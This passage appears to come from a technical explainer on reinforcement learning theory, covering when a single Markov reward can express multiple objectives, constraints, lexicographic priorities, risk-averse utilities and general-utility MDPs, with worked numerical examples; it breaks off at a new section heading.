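Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward reproduces the whole ordering, then some weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, does too.

To see why, suppose a reward R with start value J orders policies as the rule does. The rule uses only J₁ to Jₖ, so two policies that agree on all of these tie and must have the same J. Now take an occupancy measure in the interior of the polytope, where it can shift slightly in any direction. If a shift leaves J₁ to Jₖ unchanged, it must leave J unchanged too. All these start values are linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do is a weighted sum of those k plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ordering.

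In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. Suppose each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. In an MDP, the goals correspond to the members, and the returns to their utilities. Skalse and Abate still needed their own proof because Harsanyi's condition covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, while an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over them.

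A weighted sum trades the goals off at a constant rate. With weights of 1 and 2, one unit of J₂ is worth two units of J₁, however much of each the agent already expects. Skalse and Abate consider four rules without a constant rate and show that a single reward can reproduce them only in degenerate cases:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By J₁, with ties broken by J₂, and so on | All rewards that distinguish between policies are equivalent or opposite |
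| Best worst case | By the lowest of J₁ to Jₖ | One reward always has the lowest start value, or all are equivalent |
| Thresholds met | By how many start values reach their thresholds | Each threshold is one that all policies reach or none do |
| Constrained maximisation | By J₂ if J₁ is at least c; all others rank lower, by J₁ | All policies meet the constraint, none do, or the two rewards are equivalent |

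Skalse and Abate don't list equivalent rewards as an exception for the best worst case. But if R₂ is twice R₁, the lower of J₁ and J₂ always rises with J₁, so R₁ alone orders policies correctly.

The threshold rule fails because the number of thresholds a policy meets takes only a few values, while the start value under a single reward varies continuously with the policy unless it is the same for every policy. Strict priority fails because a single reward that expressed it could never rank two policies in the opposite order to J₁. By the earlier result on unhackable rewards, that reward would have to be equivalent to R₁, so it couldn't break R₁'s ties.

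### An even mix

The smallest example has one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and the second gives 0 under R₁ and 1 under R₂. At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the first action with probability p has J₁ = 10p and J₂ = 10(1 − p). If the designer wants the highest J₁ for which J₂ is at least 5, half its maximum, the best p is ½.

Under a weighted sum, the start value is 10w₁p + 10w₂(1 − p). The best p is 1 if w₁ > w₂ and 0 if w₁ < w₂. Only equal weights make p = ½ optimal, and then every policy is optimal. The best-worst-case rule also selects p = ½, so a weighted sum can't express it either. Strict priority for R₁ causes no difficulty here because the two rewards are opposites, so R₁ alone gives the ordering.

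Skalse and Abate explain such failures by suggesting that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This can't be the reason when the rule uses only start values, because stationary policies can achieve every combination of J₁ to Jₖ that history-dependent ones can. The failure occurs because the constraint requires a mixture. In this example, a fixed sequence of actions can achieve it without randomness, because at γ = 0.9 some sequence has discounted R₁ rewards that add up to exactly 5.

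Some trade-offs between goals can be achieved only by choosing at random. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent chooses once between two places and stays there for ever. One place costs (1, 0) per step and the other (0, 1). At γ = 0.9, the two deterministic choices have expected discounted costs of (9, 0) and (0, 9), and the agent can get (4.5, 4.5) only by tossing a fair coin.

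Even then, no single run is balanced, since each costs either (9, 0) or (0, 9). *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between applying a utility function to the expected returns and applying it to the returns of each run before averaging. Using expected returns suits a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power consumption and delay. Using the returns of each run suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once. If the utility function is a weighted sum, the same policy is optimal either way.

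A designer can also apply the function to the rewards at each step, which gives an ordinary Markov reward even if the function isn't linear. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three. For workers who handle toxic substances, a high dose in one day, a high total over a month and a high average over many months can each cause harm.

### Hard constraints

A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and one or more others whose start values must each be at least a given threshold. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) contrasts this model with the reward hypothesis and suggests that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

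Each constraint of this kind adds one linear condition on the occupancy measure, Σ ρ(s, a) R₂(s, a) ≥ c, so linear programming still finds the best policy in polynomial time, as *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

With a constraint, though, the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the original two-state example starts in A, and at least 5 of the 10 discounted steps must be spent staying in A. This constraint cuts the triangle of occupancy measures in two and creates a new corner halfway between "always stay" and "move from A, stay in B". The new corner is the best point, and it belongs to the policy from the first section that stays in A with probability 10/11, always stays in B and has a start value of 14. In general, with m constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most m states.

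A designer might replace the constraint with a bonus for each step spent in A. If the bonus is less than 0.8, the agent leaves A at once and violates the constraint. If it is more than 0.8, the agent never leaves, and its value from the start state under the original reward is 10 instead of 14. At exactly 0.8, the mixture is optimal, but so are both of the policies it mixes. Linear programming theory guarantees that, for any constraint some policy can meet, there is a bonus that makes the best policy meeting it optimal. But if that policy has to randomise, policies that violate the constraint are equally good under the same bonus.

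The best policy also depends on where the agent starts, and no stationary policy is best from both states. The policy above always stays in B, so an agent that starts there never reaches A, which violates the constraint. To satisfy it, that agent must move to A with some probability. But for an agent that starts in A, any probability of leaving B lowers the best achievable value.

These differences from ordinary MDPs come from the expected-utility axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with an environment that has four histories, LL, LR, RL and RR. The designer wants the highest expected first reward for which the expected second reward isn't negative. These payoffs fit the example:

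| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Suppose lottery A is a fair coin toss between RL and RR, so its expected rewards are 1 and 0, and lottery B gives LL for certain. A is better because it meets the constraint and B doesn't. Mixing each lottery equally with RR gives expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 for A's mixture, and 2 and 0 for B's. Both mixtures meet the constraint, and B's has the higher first reward, so it is better. This reversal violates independence. It happens because RR exceeds the constraint by enough to make up for the shortfall in LL.

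To show that continuity fails, keep A as it is, let B be a fair coin toss between LR and RR, with expected rewards of 0.5 and 0, and let C be LL. A is better than B, which is better than C. Any mixture of A and C that includes some C violates the constraint and is worse than B, while A alone is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues use RR as C and treat it as violating the constraint, but their independence example needs RR to satisfy it, so the version here uses LL to repair the argument.

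### Strict priority

Strict priority violates continuity but not independence. Melvin Hausner developed expected utility theory without continuity in 1954. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that the utility of an outcome may then be a list of numbers instead of a single number. Of two lotteries, the preferred one has the higher expected value in the first entry where their expected values differ. This comparison is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. Adding a multiple of an earlier entry to a later one doesn't change the ranking, because the later entry matters only when the earlier ones are tied.

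Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be, but Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two numbers are enough. Under their "safety first" axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of a particular disaster, such as a fatal accident, is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries. The disaster then has utility (−1, 0) and each safe outcome has utility (0, u), so the expected first entry is minus the probability of disaster.

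The axiom only covers comparisons between some risk and no risk, but together with independence it implies that a smaller risk is better than a larger one. Suppose one lottery has a 1 per cent chance of disaster and another has a 2 per cent chance. Independence lets us ignore the 1 per cent chance they share. That leaves a safe lottery and one with about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The safe one is better, so the original lottery with the smaller risk is better too. If the two risks are equal, two safe lotteries remain, and the one with the higher expected utility is better.

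For sequences of steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, with an exception for steps that end a run. Suppose that whatever follows a step e has utility (u₁, u₂). If e itself is safe and doesn't end the run, the utility of the whole is

(u₁, (1 + u₁) r(e) + γ(e) u₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so rewards count only in runs without a disaster. For example, suppose one step gives a reward of 10, and the next leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives 20, with no discounting. The second step has utility (−0.1, 18), and the two steps together have (−0.1, 27), because the total reward of 30 counts only with probability 0.9. For longer lists of priorities, r(e) becomes a list of rewards and a triangular matrix replaces the discount.

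Shakerinava and colleagues call the resulting model a lexicographic MDP. They prove that if the discounts on all entries are below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every state, as in an ordinary MDP. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only actions with the best list of action values. Constrained MDPs have neither property in general, because constraints violate independence as well as continuity. Lexicographic MDPs violate only continuity, so the main theorem about optimal policies doesn't depend on it.

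As stated, the result doesn't cover the safety-first reward, whose first entry has no discount. The conclusion still holds for this reward if its second entry has a discount below 1. Each state has a lowest achievable probability of disaster, and an agent achieves it by using only actions that don't raise this probability. Choosing among those actions is an ordinary discounted problem once we adjust the transition probabilities to describe only the runs that stay safe.

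Strict priority can make an agent give up a large return for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose one route has a one in a million chance of a crash and a return of 100, and another has a two in a million chance and a return of 1,000. An agent that puts safety first takes the first route, and would even if the second had a return of a billion. In a realistic environment almost every choice changes the risk slightly, so the return would rarely affect the agent's decision. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority is appropriate only for goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

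They also compare the method with penalties and constraints on a path-planning problem where the shortest path to a target crosses an unsafe region. The agent goes around the region under strict priority, or under a constraint that allows no time in it. In their example, a penalty leads to a shorter path through part of the region, and so does a constraint that allows some risk.

### Goals with different discount factors

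So far all the goals have had the same discount factor. When their discount factors differ, even adding up their returns can fail. Suppose an agent can relax or work each day. Relaxing gives 3 towards one goal, with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 2 towards another, with a discount factor of 0.9. Viewed from today, relaxing tomorrow is worth only 1.5, while working tomorrow is worth 1.8. The best plan is therefore to relax today and work every day afterwards, for a total value of 3 + 18 = 21. But if the agent adds up the two returns afresh each morning, it makes the same plan every day and never works, which gives a total value of only 6.

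Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022), in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, connect this kind of procrastination with an impossibility theorem. They show that a Markov reward can't always satisfy the expected-utility axioms together with two further conditions. The first is that options equally good for every goal are equally good overall. The second is the time consistency discussed earlier, which they call dynamic consistency.

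In the example, by Harsanyi's theorem, the agent must maximise a weighted sum of the two returns. Because there is only one state, a Markov reward must use the same weights every day. But to keep to today's plan, the agent has to multiply the weight of relaxing relative to working by 0.5/0.9 after each day. These two requirements conflict unless the discount factors are equal or one of the goals has no weight.

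*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a fuller version of the work, solves the problem by letting the weights depend on the history. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per goal, the goal's current weight. In the example, the agent would then relax on the first day and work from the second day on.

Under this solution, the relative weight of the goal with the lower discount factor falls to about 0.3 per cent of its starting value after ten days. If the goals belong to different people, the person who cares most about the near future soon has almost no influence. Whether that is fair depends on why the first day's weights should bind the agent later.

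### Keeping all the trade-offs

A designer who doesn't want to choose a rule in advance can ask for the whole set of achievable values. Feinstein and colleagues extend the Bellman equation to this case. They consider policies that depend only on the current state and the time. Each policy has a value function that gives k numbers for every state, and 𝒱 is the set of all these value functions. Any rule for the first step followed by any of these policies is another such policy, and every such policy has this form. So if we take each member of 𝒱 as the value from the second step onward, combine it with every possible first-step rule and collect the results, we get 𝒱 again.

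Unlike the ordinary optimality equation, this one has more than one solution, including the empty set. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, J₂ is always 10 − J₁, so we can describe each policy by J₁ alone. The achievable values of J₁ run from 0 to 10, including both ends. The same interval without 0 also solves the equation. Feinstein and colleagues prove that 𝒱 is the solution that contains all the others.

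If the best trade-off is chosen separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy that achieves them all. In another of their examples, the agent moves between two states at random regardless of its actions, and one action has cost (1, 0) while the other has cost (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, some policy has a total cost of (10, 0) from the first state, and some policy has (0, 10) from the second. No single policy in the class achieves both, because it would have to take only the first action when starting from the first state and only the second when starting from the second, even though the agent can reach the same state at the same time step from either start. This conflict doesn't arise in an ordinary MDP, where one policy is best from every state.

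### When a weighted sum is enough

Skalse and Abate's theorem is about the ordering of all policies. A designer who needs only a good optimal policy in one known environment can do much more with a single reward. The achievable combinations of J₁ to Jₖ form a convex polytope, so any policy that can't be improved for one goal without becoming worse for another maximises some weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ with positive weights. Other policies may tie with it, as they do when a constraint requires a mixture.

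Strict priority between two goals is easier to imitate. With finitely many deterministic policies, there is a smallest nonzero difference in J₁ between any two of them, and a largest difference in J₂. If M is larger than the largest J₂ difference divided by the smallest nonzero J₁ difference, the reward MR₁ + R₂ ranks all deterministic policies exactly as strict priority does and has the same optimal policies. It still misranks some random policies, because their differences in J₁ can be arbitrarily small.

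Shakerinava and colleagues also note that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, but the right M depends on that environment. In the example with two routes, the safer route is optimal only if the penalty for a crash is more than about 900 million. If the routes' crash risks differed by only one in a billion, that threshold would be about 900 billion, and an agent with a penalty of one billion would take the riskier route.

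## Can a reward express a dislike of risk?

Skalse and Abate introduce the problem of risk with a choice between a certain return of 5 and a fair coin toss that returns 11 or nothing. The toss has an expected return of 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it, though many people would rather have the 5.

Expected utility theory represents a dislike of risk with a concave function of the return, such as the square root, which rises less steeply as the return grows. The square root of the certain return of 5 is 2.24, while the expected square root for the toss is half of √11, or 1.66, so the certain return is better. If this is the only choice the agent ever makes, the designer can use the square roots as the rewards.

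That stops working when rewards add up over many steps. Suppose one machine tosses a coin once and then either pays 1 at every step or never pays anything. Another tosses a coin at every step and pays 1 for each head. At γ = 0.9, both have an expected return of 5. The first machine's return is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.15. Someone who dislikes risk would choose the second. But applying a function to each payment still gives both machines the same expected return, because at any given step both pay 1 with probability ½.

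Applying a curved function, such as the square root, to each reward can also create preferences where there is no risk. Without discounting, one payment of 4 and four payments of 1 have the same total, but their square roots add up to 2 and 4, so the agent would prefer the four payments.

### Why only straight-line changes are possible

A return is a sum, so each step's contribution doesn't depend on the rewards at other steps. If utility is a strictly concave function of the return, a good first step adds less utility when the second step is also good. So with a fixed discount factor, no Markov reward has a return that equals a strictly concave function of another reward's return on every trajectory, unless that other reward is the same at every step.

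Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. If γ is at least ½ and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then their returns satisfy

G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0.

Such a change only rescales and shifts the return, so it does not affect the agent's attitude to risk. The theorem rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities of the return, which are the ones economists most often use for risk aversion.

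The proof uses trajectories that mix two state–action pairs, the best and the worst under R₁. When γ is at least ½, some sequence of these two pairs gives the best one any chosen share of the total discounted weight, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. If a third pair's reward is 30 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest, repeating that pair for ever gives the same R₁ return as a sequence in which the best pair has 30 per cent of the weight. These two trajectories must also tie under R₂, so the third pair's R₂ reward is 30 per cent of the way from the worst pair's R₂ reward to the best pair's. The same argument applies to every other pair.

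The theorem needs a condition on γ, a question Skalse and Abate leave open. A counterexample at γ = 0.1 uses two rewards, one that gives 0, 1 and 2 for three actions and another that gives 0, 1 and 3 for the same actions. Under both, the first step at which two trajectories differ decides which is better, because all later rewards can't make up a difference of 1 at that step. The two rewards therefore rank all trajectories the same way, but neither return is an affine function of the other.

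The theorem also covers sequences of states and actions that can't occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note that other transformations are possible in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state and the original rewards stop at the ends of the branches. There the final state determines which rewards the agent has collected, so the designer can adjust the reward at the end of each branch to match any utility. They consider this exception unhelpful in practice, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward would produce different behaviour in another one.

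### Penalising variance

Another way to discourage risk is to maximise the mean return minus λ times its variance. Bowling and colleagues describe an environment in which this requires memory. Chance first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then the agent picks a further reward of 0 or 1. Without discounting, the deterministic policies compare as follows:

| Second reward | Mean | Variance | Mean minus λ times variance |
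|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
| Same as chance paid | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Opposite of what chance paid | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Once λ exceeds 2, the best policy is to pick the opposite of the first payment, which guarantees a total of 1. If the state doesn't record the first payment, the best available policy is to pick 1 every time, which scores only 0.5 at λ = 4. Under any Markov reward on these states, some policy that ignores the first payment is optimal, so no such reward can make picking the opposite the only optimal behaviour.

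Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom and note that adding the first payment to the state overcomes it. This solves the problem in their example, but the objective also violates the independence axiom. At λ = 4, it ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0. Now mix each equally with a certain 0. The first mixture is a coin toss for 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second is still a certain 0, which scores 0. The objective therefore ranks receiving nothing above a free 50% chance of winning 1. No reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce that ranking.

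The objective is also inconsistent over time. Once the random reward has turned out to be 1, no uncertainty remains, so an agent that reapplied the objective at that point would choose another reward of 1 instead of the 0 it had planned.

### Exponential utility and its Bellman equation

An objective can have no Markov reward and still be easy to optimise. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by dynamic programming, which here means working backwards from the end of the run. Their setting has a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Exponential utility is one such objective. It gives a random return G the value

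U(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

The agent is averse to risk when β is negative and seeks risk when β is positive. As β approaches zero, U approaches the expected return. At β = −0.1, the coin toss for 11 or nothing is worth 4.06, less than the certain 5. If G has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then U is μ + βσ²/2, although Marthe and colleagues leave out the factor of ½.

The optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation that dates from 1972. With h counting the steps, and a value of 0 after the last one, it is

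Vₕ(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₕ₊₁(s′))].

The equation works because exp(β(r + G)) = exp(βr) exp(βG). The reward the agent has already collected multiplies the exponentials for all its options by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect which option is best.

This objective has no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor, but it does have one if the discount can vary with each step. Let u(G) = 1 − exp(−0.1G), which ranks lotteries as U does at β = −0.1. Then

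u(r + G) = (1 − exp(−0.1r)) + exp(−0.1r) u(G).

This is a reward plus a multiplier on everything that follows, which is the form used in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. For example, a payment of 5 becomes a reward of 0.39 with a multiplier of 0.61. If no payment is negative, then no multiplier exceeds 1 and the preference satisfies all five axioms. Skalse and Abate's result about exponential utility therefore depends on their keeping γ fixed.

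If the original payments are discounted, the return from step t onwards is multiplied by γᵗ when valued from the start, so the agent has to use βγᵗ in place of β at that step. With β = −0.1 and γ = 0.9, it refuses the coin toss if the choice comes at step 10 but accepts it at step 11. Dynamic programming still finds the best policy, but as Marthe and colleagues note, the policy is no longer stationary.

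### What else can dynamic programming optimise?

Marthe and colleagues prove that exponential utility, with the expected return as its limiting case, is the only continuous objective that this kind of dynamic programming can optimise exactly in every environment. Other objectives qualify only if they rank return distributions in the same way. An objective is continuous if a small shift in the distribution of returns changes it only slightly.

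An objective has to meet two conditions. The first is a weak form of independence: mixing must not reverse a preference, because the agent chooses its action in one state without regard to what would happen in others. The second is that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference either, because the agent chooses without knowing what it has already collected. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the first condition and continuity leave only expected utilities. Under the second, shifting the return by c has to leave the ranking of lotteries unchanged, so

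f(x + c) = a(c) f(x) + b(c), with a(c) > 0.

The only continuous, increasing solutions are straight lines and exponentials. The square root fails, for example, because an agent with nothing prefers the certain 5 to the toss, but an agent that already has 100 prefers the toss. With 100, the certain option gives √105 ≈ 10.25 and the toss gives an average of 10.27.

The theorem applies even to distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent tracks the entire distribution of future returns from each state. The extra information doesn't help because it doesn't include past returns. Objectives that aren't continuous, such as the median, can fall outside the theorem, but the median fails the first condition anyway.

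Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. An agent can compute the variance, for instance, by working backwards with the means of G and G² together, since (r + G)² = r² + 2rG + G². Other quantities, such as the average of the worst tenth of returns, generally require approximating the whole distribution. For an approximation that uses N equally likely values at each step, Marthe and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

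### Carrying the total in the state

Since the obstacle is that the agent doesn't know what it has collected, the natural remedy is to augment the state with that total. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this number the stock. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and after a reward r it changes from c to

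c′ = (c + r)/γ.

A designer who wants a return of exactly 3 can set c₀ = −3 and penalise the stock's final distance from zero. If the agent receives 1 at the first step and γ is 0.9, the stock becomes (−3 + 1)/0.9 ≈ −2.22. The shortfall is larger than 2 because the next reward will be multiplied by 0.9.

The stock turns many objectives into ordinary rewards. Without discounting, an expected utility f has the reward

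f(new stock) − f(old stock).

This is the history-dependent reward from the discussion of the expected-utility axioms, except that it depends only on the agent's current wealth instead of the whole history. If utility is the square root of wealth, a payment of 5 gives a reward of 2.24 to an agent with nothing and 0.25 to an agent with 100.

For runs of limited length without discounting, this method can optimise any expected utility, apart from cases where random payments make the expected rewards infinite. With discounting, f also has to rank lotteries the same way when every amount shrinks by the factor γ. For endless runs, Ávila Pires and colleagues guarantee success only if the slope of f is bounded as well:

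| Objective | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|
| Expected distance from a target | Finite runs and endless discounted runs |
| Average of the worst share of returns | The same, after a search for the best c₀ |
| Expected squared distance from a target | Finite runs |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | Finite runs |
| Exponential utility | Finite runs without discounting |

The probability of exceeding a threshold can fail as an objective when a run can go on forever. In one example, the agent can either wait and receive a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 and stop. Its objective is to maximize the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, because the reward is still positive after discounting. An agent that checks only one step at a time can therefore put off taking the reward forever.

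The second row of the table is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a common measure of risk in finance. For the toss between 11 and 0, the average of the worst 75 per cent of outcomes is 3.67. CVaR violates independence, so it isn't an expected utility. But Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that for the worst share τ it equals

max over c₀ of (−c₀ + (1/τ) E[min(c₀ + G, 0)]).

For any fixed c₀, the expectation is an expected utility that penalises only returns below −c₀. An agent can optimise this expected utility if its state includes the stock, and an outer search then finds the best c₀. In the example, the best c₀ is −11, which gives 11 − 5.5/0.75 = 3.67.

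The same approach works for a family of measures called optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form

max over t of (t + E[g(G − t)])

for some utility function g. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) treats them by running policies from a chosen starting value in an augmented MDP. Mean minus λ times variance belongs to this family, with g(x) = x − λx². In the environment with two payments, setting λ = 4 and t = 1 gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 utilities of −4, 1 and −2. An agent that knows the first payment then picks the opposite, as it should. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) also uses an enlarged MDP, which it calls "lifted", to write many objectives on the distribution of accumulated reward as a dynamic programme.

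Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that rewards on the stock-augmented state can reproduce only expected utilities. Dynamic programming can optimise a slightly wider range of objectives. For example, suppose every policy with any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable, and all others are equally good. This ranking isn't an expected utility, but in finite undiscounted runs an agent can still optimise it by tracking the distribution of returns as well as the stock.

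The stock also lets one trained agent pursue different targets. In the video game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single neural network that could aim for various final scores, depending on the starting stock. Abel and Ho mention that this approach also makes it possible to aim to keep a return within a range. However, the state now includes a continuous number, and Marthe and colleagues note that such algorithms require much more computation in practice.

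### Risk within a run

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure to the distribution of step rewards under the policy's occupancy measure, instead of to the return. For a fixed t, the objective is an ordinary Markov reward, t + g(R(s, a) − t), on the original states. An outer search finds the best t.

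This avoids the need for a stock, but it measures risk in the step rewards rather than in the return. The two coin-tossing machines have the same distribution of step rewards, so the measure treats them as equally risky. It can also rate a policy as risky when nothing is random. In the original two-state example, "move from A, stay in B" has a certain return of 18, but a tenth of its discounted weight is on a reward of 0. "Always stay" has a certain return of 10 and a reward of 1 at every step. The average of the worst tenth of step rewards is 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so "always stay" is better by this measure. That ranking makes sense if each bad step does harm of its own, but not if only the total matters.

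Lee and colleagues also allow constraints of this kind, such as a minimum for the worst tenth of outcomes on a second reward. For each fixed t, they add the constraints to the objective with adjustable weights, so a standard learning algorithm can do most of the optimization. They prove that this change doesn't affect the optimal value if, for every t in a range around the best one, some policy meets all the constraints with room to spare.

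Risk can also matter when the objective depends on how often the agent visits each state. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, apply exponential utility to each run's score on such an objective. In their example, a robot tries to divide its time evenly among three rooms, but moving between the second and third rooms may damage it permanently. The robot tries to reach the third room if it is only slightly averse to risk, but a more risk-averse robot alternates between the two safe rooms and always gets the same intermediate score. Because the best policy can depend on the whole history, Santos and colleagues convert the problem into a larger MDP and plan in it by simulating possible futures. This method can provably get as close to the optimum as desired.

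## Can a reward express goals about how a policy spreads its visits?

The robot that tries to divide its time evenly among three rooms has a goal about proportions, so no single visit to a room is good or bad in itself. A general-utility objective can express this goal by scoring each policy as f(ρ), where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure and f can be any function. An ordinary reward is the case where f is linear. Let d be ρ scaled to sum to 1, so that it gives the shares of the agent's discounted time.

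| Goal | Score to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) |
| Cover the states evenly | −Σ d(s) log d(s) |
| Match a demonstrator with shares d′ | −½ Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a))² |
| Earn reward but stay near a reference policy π₀ | Σ d(s, a) [R(s, a) − β log(π/π₀)] |

The second score is the entropy of the visits. It is 0 if the agent spends all its time in one state and log n if it divides its time equally among n states. All four scores are concave in d. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) maximise the concave function f in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, while other authors minimise −f and call the problem a convex MDP.

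### Curved scores and flat rewards

Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, and a policy takes the first action with probability p. The entropy of its actions, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is highest only at p = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693. No reward makes this even mix the only optimal policy, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses this example. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument to prove that for some convex MDPs, no reward has the same set of optima.

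A curved score can still have the same optimal set as a reward. If a demonstrator always takes action 1 out of three, the best-matching policy does the same, and a reward of 1 for action 1 makes that policy the only optimal one. But no reward reproduces this score's full ordering of policies. "Always 2" and "always 3" both score −1 for matching, while an even mix of the two scores −0.75, and a reward that ties the first two must tie the mix with them. A reward can reproduce the whole ordering only if f ranks occupancy measures exactly as some linear function does.

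The size of this loss depends on the environment. In the two-state example, starting in A, "always move" spends 52.6 per cent of its discounted time in A. The entropy of its visits is 0.692, just below the maximum of 0.693, so a plain reward for moving produces almost even coverage.

### The slope of f as a reward

Close to the current policy's occupancy measure, a smooth f is nearly linear, and its slope in each direction can serve as a reward. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build an algorithm on this:

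1. Estimate the shares d of the current mixture of policies.
2. Set each reward to the slope of f at d. For entropy this is −log d − 1, so rare visits pay more.
3. Find an optimal policy for that reward by any ordinary method.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small probability η, scale down the others, and go back to step 1.

At the start of each run the agent draws one policy from the mixture and keeps to it, which averages the occupancy measures.

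Suppose the mixture in the one-state example has shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Leaving out the constant −1, the rewards are 0.11 for the first action and 2.30 for the second, so the new policy is "always take the second action". With η = 0.1, the first action's share falls to 0.81, then 0.73, and after six rounds it is 0.48. The first action now has the higher reward, and from then on its share alternates between about 0.48 and 0.53. Every policy the algorithm adds is deterministic and has an entropy of 0, so only the mixture has high entropy.

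To prove that this works, let g be the gap between the best possible score and the current one. A concave function lies below its tangent plane, so under the slope reward the best policy beats the current mixture by at least g. Moving a fraction η of the way towards the new policy gains at least ηg, minus an error of order η²L, where L measures how quickly the slope changes. Apart from this error, each round therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − η, so the gap shrinks until it is of order ηL.

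Entropy has an infinite slope for a state the agent never visits, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. This makes the worst-case guarantee very weak. With ten states and a permitted gap of 0.1, the guarantee holds only after about two million rounds.

They also give a six-state example in which averaging two policies state by state produces less entropy than the two policies have on average. This is why the algorithm mixes whole policies.

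### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues reach a more general method from another direction. A concave f is the lowest of its tangent planes, and each tangent plane is a reward r plus a constant c(r):

f(d) = min over r of [Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + c(r)].

Maximising f is then a game in which one player picks a policy to make the bracketed expression large and the other picks a reward to make it small.

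When the objective is the entropy of two actions, the reward player picks probabilities q and sets the reward for action a to −log q(a). If the policy player favours the first action, the reward player raises q for that action, which lowers its reward. The game settles at q = ½, where both actions have a reward of 0.693. Every policy earns 0.693 under this final reward, so the reward alone gives the agent no reason to mix. But the even mix is the only policy whose expected reward the reward player can't push below 0.693. If the policy always took the first action, the reward player could set q to 1 for that action and reduce the reward to 0.

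In general, the slope of f at the best d is a reward under which the best policy is optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. For matching a demonstrator, the slope is d′ − d, which rewards the agent for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the agent does. When the match is exact, this reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal under it.

The solution is therefore the average of the policies played, and the last reward doesn't determine it. If both players use good learning algorithms, the average after K rounds is within order 1/√K of the optimum. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm is the case where the reward player uses the objective's slope at the average so far and the policy player solves each MDP fully. The "enough" in Zahavy and colleagues' title means that an algorithm for ordinary rewards is enough as a subroutine, although their lemma shows that a fixed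 reward is not enough to express the goal.

### Does a changing reward still express the goal?

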